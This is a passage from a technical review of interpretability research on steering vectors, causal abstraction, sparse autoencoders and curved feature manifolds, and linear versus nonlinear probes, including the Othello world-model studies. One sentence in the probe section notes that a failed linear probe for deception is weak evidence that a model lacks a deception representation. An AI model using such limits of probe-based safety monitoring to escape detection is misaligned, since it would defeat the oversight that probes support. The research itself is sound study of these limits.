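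α − 0.5, 2α − 2, 3α − 4.5 and 4α − 8

At α = 1 the first behaviour wins, at α = 2 the second, at α = 3 the third and at α = 4 the fourth. A similar example can model the other experiment. If one vector raises three scores by 3, 0 and 2, and another raises them by 0, 3 and 2, each vector alone produces a different behaviour, but their sum raises the scores by 3, 3 and 4, so the third behaviour wins. Every score in these examples is a linear function of the activation. In a real model, negative sentiment doesn't have to exclude everything else, so this is probably not the whole explanation, but it shows that a vector can behave this way by mixing several linear features.

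The experiments do undermine a common inference in steering research, that a vector which produces a behaviour must be the model's direction for the corresponding concept. Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can answer that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because an optimiser found them by searching thousands of dimensions for a strange effect, and the model may never use those directions on its own.

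Hewitt anticipates and rejects this objection. Researchers often get steering vectors by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, or by taking a latent from an SAE. Hewitt sees no reason to call these more natural than optimised vectors, since averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and optimised vectors steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may be truly linear, but thinks safety work shouldn't depend on it.

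Some evidence suggests that ordinary steering vectors are no better. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts break down into the SAE latents for the same concepts. Across four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model from 2024, the matching latent ranked in the top 20 no more than 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. The steering vectors may not be the model's features, or the SAE latents may not be, and this result doesn't show which.

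### Searching without assuming linearity

Nonlinear methods could find the onion representations that linear methods can miss, but a sufficiently flexible search will find whatever structure we look for, whether or not it is there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm.

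The test that Csordás and colleagues used for position subspaces is an example of causal abstraction. An invertible function called the alignment map converts an activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm being tested. The researcher replaces the values of those coordinates with values from a run on another input, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. If the output always matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. The alignment map is usually a rotation, which builds in the assumption that variables occupy linear subspaces.

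Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. Their theorem states that every algorithm for a task then matches every network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers.
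- The network solves the task.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that every input produces a unique activation. This lets the map act as a lookup table. It can identify the input, compute the variable that the algorithm calls for and, after the swap, choose an activation that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the test is meant to find in the network. The proof's assumptions can fail in practice, and it doesn't show whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

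Sutter and colleagues trained maps to align an algorithm with Pythia, a family of language models from 2023. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, when the weights were random. Nonlinear maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

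When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, the match broke down, so new data can expose some false matches. They leaned towards the linear hypothesis in this case because the success of linear maps followed the model's own progress more closely, but they could not formally justify this preference.

Their dilemma is that linear maps may miss nonlinear representations, while unrestricted maps make it possible to find algorithms everywhere. The onion experiments suggest a middle course. Csordás and colleagues looked at the gates, guessed a specific form of storage and tested that form rather than searching over all nonlinear functions. At size 64, their intervention had 2,176 adjustable numbers, about as many as a rotation of the same space. It could still fail, and reached only 41% on the size-64 network that trained without feedback. The drawback is that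 researchers must guess the form first.

Even linear maps can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether Pythia-1B uses a singular or plural verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The model handles English grammar well and does not follow this rule. But its activations contain a direction that separates male from female subjects and another that pushes the verb towards the plural. A rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions linked these directions, so that swapping the gender value moved the activation along the verb direction.

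The same method found a much more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, the "carry the one" in two-digit addition. But deleting the two dimensions involved only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't using them, though not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

Sutter and colleagues also propose a way to tell such parasites from real features, which partly provides the definition of naturalness that Hewitt asked for. They moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For real subject-verb agreement, ordinary singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, ordinary inputs all lay in a region where the output did not change, and only the intervention moved them out of it. A similar test of Hewitt's direction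 would show whether ordinary prompts ever reach the four strengths that produce the four behaviours.

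## What do these results mean for sparse autoencoders and probes?

An SAE has to represent circles and other curves with single directions. It can do so accurately, but it tends to spread one concept across many latents.

### Why an SAE breaks up a circle

An SAE converts an activation x into a list z of latent strengths and then rebuilds the activation as zD. Each row of D is one latent's direction, with length 1. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, training looks for the matrices W and D that minimise

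‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where z = ReLU(xW)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, for example by the sum of their strengths, with weight λ. Some designs instead allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once. The ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, so an SAE can add a latent's direction but not subtract it.

Three latents 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1. A point halfway between two of them needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2. With seven latents, one at each weekday, each day needs only one active latent, which lowers the sparsity penalty. For a point halfway between two days, the nearest latent alone leaves an error of sin(π/7), about 0.43. Adding the second latent removes that error and brings the total strength to 1.11. With fourteen evenly spaced latents, the error would be 0.22 and the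 total 1.03. Each extra latent lowers the training loss a little, even though three can already rebuild the circle.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on points from a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) and found that the loss could keep falling until dozens of latents represented the circle. They worry that an SAE might use too many of its limited latents this way and miss other features. If weekdays are common in the training text, a thirtieth latent on their circle may lower the loss more than the first latent for a rare feature.

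### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points on manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each m is a point on one manifold, each f maps that manifold into activation space, and only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it. The group can have at most as many latents as the manifold's subspace has dimensions, so the limit for a circle is two, even though a single angle specifies a point on it.

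They prove that capture follows if k latents span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and the cosine between any two latents in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, where k = 2, that limit is 1/3. Neighbouring latents in the seven-weekday dictionary have a cosine of 0.62, so the theorem doesn't apply to the kind of dictionary that the sparsity penalty favours. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder that can use negative strengths. Without them, two latents can cover only the wedge between their directions, not a whole circle.

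An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold may tile it, with different latents covering different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, which they call shattering and dilution.

| Regime | Number of latents | How they fire |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most the dimension of the manifold's subspace | All together, everywhere on the manifold |
| Shattering | Many | Nearly one at a time, each in its own region |
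| Dilution | Many | In overlapping groups that change along the manifold |

Dilution is the hardest to interpret because a diluted circle has several partly redundant latents for each stretch of the week. A shattered circle at least has one latent for Monday and another for Tuesday.

They first looked for these regimes in artificial data. They made 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed each in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each test point was a sum of points from four of the manifolds. They then trained SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once, and measured how well a few latents could rebuild each manifold's contribution. Results were best when about four latents could be active. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when fewer could be active, and the SAE moved into dilution when many more could.

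Even the best setting can't have achieved full capture. Each manifold needs between one and four dimensions, so reconstructing four of them takes about ten active latents on average. The experiment shows that the sparsity setting changes how an SAE divides up a manifold, but it doesn't show that choosing the right setting is enough for full capture.

For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They examined nine concepts, including colour, temperature, age, weekdays and years. None of the designs produced compact capture. Adding latents to a concept's group kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the concept needed. For the concept of years, most SAEs learned some latents that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade.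 This resembles the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, which also has a dial with period 10.

The results are good evidence of how current SAEs handle a curve. They are little help in estimating how many of a model's features are curves, because the researchers expected all nine concepts to be continuous or structured.

### Which SAE failures does this explain?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents. Tiling could explain this, because seven latents can cover a circle equally well from any starting angle. Bhalla and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing SAEs of different designs. The latents' directions matched poorly, as did their activity on random text, but their joint activity matched well on inputs from a single manifold. This supports the explanation for the concepts tested, but it doesn't show how much of the mismatch across a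 whole dictionary comes from manifolds.

They also use tiling to explain why steering with a single latent is often brittle. On the idealised weekday circle, adding the Friday latent at strength 1 to the point for Tuesday gives a point 0.45 from the centre, halfway between the directions of Wednesday and Thursday. At strength 3, the result points within 12 degrees of Friday but is more than twice as far from the centre as any real weekday. To reach Friday, one would also have to remove the Tuesday component.

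The third failure is in automatic labelling, where a language model reads the texts that activate a latent and describes what they share. If a latent covers only a fragment of a curve, the label can miss the concept or describe one that isn't there. For both steering and labelling, Bhalla and colleagues argue from the geometry and don't test whether treating the latents as groups fixes the problem. Steering can also fail for other reasons, and Hewitt's experiments had already shown that a vector can steer a model well without representing one of its features.

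### Putting the pieces back together

If one concept is spread over many latents, researchers can try to group them afterwards. Engels and colleagues did this by clustering latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by how they fire. They record each latent as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

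The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The link between latents i and j, Jᵢⱼ, measures how strongly they fire together or avoid each other, after accounting for the other latents. Latents that capture a manifold have positive links, those that shatter it have negative links, and dilution produces a mixture. The method therefore looks for groups with strong links of either sign, then checks that each group's activity has few dimensions.

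In a comparison on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising links separated the concepts clearly, but similarity of direction did not. The test was very small, though, and clustering by direction had earlier found the weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. On a full SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found one that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of analysis a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

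Another approach is to change the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), by Fel, Kowal and colleagues, replaces single latents with blocks, each a small group of directions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines a version that keeps only the blocks with the largest total length. A block's length is the same at every angle of a circle, so training no longer rewards splitting the circle into pieces, and one block can represent a whole colour circle. On vision models, blocks described activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. But *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that training may not put a concept in one block even when it would fit.

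### Could the curves consist of one-dimensional features?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the ordinary SAE. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few one-dimensional "atoms". They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that still rebuilds every activation must sometimes use at least twice as many features. They also prove that a well-trained SAE too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones, provided its sparsity setting is right.

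This predicts that SAEs are more stable than their reputation suggests. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a counterpart in every larger SAE, meaning a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with theirs. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for the baseline, principal components.

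A tiled circle could pass this test too. If two SAEs each place seven latents evenly around the same circle, the latents can be paired with a cosine of at least 0.90, whatever the starting angles. Peng and colleagues also used a stricter count, which excluded any pair where either latent had another possible partner. Most tilings would fail it, but the share under this count was still 25–57% across datasets, so tilings can't explain most of the matches. However, a result about most latents doesn't show what happens with weekdays or colours.

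Peng and colleagues also offer an explanation for feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE breaks into narrower ones in a larger SAE. In one case, a 512-latent SAE had a latent for inputs starting with "a", but no latent in the 2,048-latent SAE covered all of these inputs. Its latent for "ab" combined 0.85 parts of the "ab" direction with 0.36 parts of the "a" direction, a mixture they call a molecule. The 131,072-latent SAE had separate latents for "a" and "ab". The splitting disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so it may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

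To study curves, Peng and colleagues took the 366 dates of a leap year and picked out twelve month-related latents in the largest SAE. They plotted the principal components of the latents' activation strengths, ignoring the latents' directions, and recovered the curve that the dates form in the original embeddings. Eight latents gave the same result for 374 vivid colours. They conclude that one-dimensional features can produce a curve simply by firing in correlated ways.

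This shows that both views fit the same picture, but it doesn't favour atoms. Latents that tile a circle also fire over overlapping stretches of it, and their activations together trace the circle just as well. The researchers also chose the latents by inspection, so the result shows that suitable sets exist, not that they are typical.

The directions that this analysis left out would be more informative. The atomic theory requires any small set of atoms to have independent directions, because otherwise different combinations could give the same activation. Twelve month atoms would therefore have to span twelve dimensions, with none close to redundant, whereas twelve tiles on a circle would lie in or near a plane, with a cosine of about 0.87 between neighbours. Karkada and colleagues showed that real month curves have some ripples in further dimensions, so the answer may be a matter of degree.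 For the "a" family, the typical cosine between latents fell from 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.01 in the largest SAE. A similar fall for months and colours would favour the atomic theory.

Another test is to keep enlarging the SAE. If months are atoms, the number of month latents should stop growing, but if the latents tile a curve, their number can keep growing as the tiles get finer. Both tests should use the same activations. So far, Peng and colleagues have studied the output of embedding models, while Bhalla and colleagues have studied a middle layer of a model that generates text.

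### Storing a feature and reading it

Even if every feature is a direction, superposition can make linear readout fail. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish storing features linearly from reading them linearly, and calculate how many dimensions linear reading needs. If each feature j has direction aⱼ and strength zⱼ, a probe for feature i with weights bᵢ returns

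bᵢᵀx = zᵢbᵢᵀaᵢ + Σ zⱼbᵢᵀaⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. That sum is interference, and an accurate probe has to keep it small.

Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. If a reader may use a nonlinear method, older results in a field called compressed sensing show that about

k log(m/k)

dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. The method searches all the feature lists that could have produced the activation for the one with the smallest total strength. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least about

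(k²/log k) log(m/k)

are necessary.

The k² comes from interference between features. If k features are active and the total error must stay below ε, each overlap between a probe and another feature's direction should be below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of around 1/√d, so d has to grow with k².

The number of possible features, m, matters much less than the number active at once. Going from a million possible features to a billion raises log m by only 50%. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading, but only about doubles those needed for nonlinear reading. A network can therefore store a huge number of features for linear use, as long as few are active at a time. These are worst-case bounds, which hold for every possible combination of active features. On a typical text, some of the interference may cancel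 out, so a probe can do better than the worst case.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe hardly changes the bound. Neither can reverse the order of two scores, so if the new probe separates texts with a feature from texts without it, some threshold on the linear score could too. The same limit applies to the encoder of a ReLU-based SAE, which could learn every feature's direction correctly and still be wrong about which features are active.

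Garg and colleagues also show that a good probe can point in a different direction from the feature it measures. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) measures "cat" perfectly and is unaffected by "happy", and the probe (0, 1) does the reverse. Adding the "cat" probe's weights to an activation would also lower the reading for "happy", so they would make a poor steering vector.

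### The wrong question about Othello

Linear probes of the Othello model failed at first for a different reason. Their labels didn't match the feature that the network used. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer on sequences of moves in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's discs. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to choose a legal move 99.99% of the time.

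Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained model than on one with random weights. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

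| Probe | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when mt = 1 and white when mt = −1. If all four combinations are equally common, mt is uncorrelated with both m and t, so neither helps a linear probe find the colour, but a nonlinear probe can find it by multiplying them.

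The linear colour probe's score fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that the linear probe reached.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. They added vectors to the activations to change who owned a disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the vectors reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had used a nonlinear probe to make more complicated edits, which left an average of 0.12 errors.

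### What can a probe establish?

A linear probe's high accuracy on new data shows that a linear function of the activation recovers the feature, at that layer and on data of that kind. That is enough to use the probe as a detector, however the network stores its other features. Showing that the model uses the feature requires an intervention, because the probe's accuracy only shows that the feature can be recovered.

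A linear probe's failure shows less than its success. The information may be absent, the network may represent a related feature instead, interference from other features may be too strong, or the network may store the information nonlinearly. Interference should get worse as more features become active, so comparing the probe's results on simple and complex inputs could help identify it. In safety monitoring, a failed linear probe for deception is therefore weak evidence that the model has no representation of deception.

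Nonlinear probes are useful for finding information that linear probes miss. As a control, Li and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes on a model with random weights, and those probes had error rates of at least 25%. The probes therefore weren't just computing the board from traces of the moves that any network would preserve. Training had made the board much easier to recover, which gave others a reason to look for a better description of how the model represented it.

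The mistake was to infer the form of the network's representation from the form of the probe. The network stored whose disc it was, and the probe converted that into a colour. A more flexible probe can compute more itself, and in the extreme case it can be a lookup table, as in Sutter and colleagues' proof. Better ways to learn how a network stores a feature are therefore to test a specific form, as Csordás and colleagues did with the onion, or to look for a related feature that a linear probe can read. If the aim is only to detect the feature, it doesn't matter whether the network or the probe does the last step, as long as the probe keeps working on new data.
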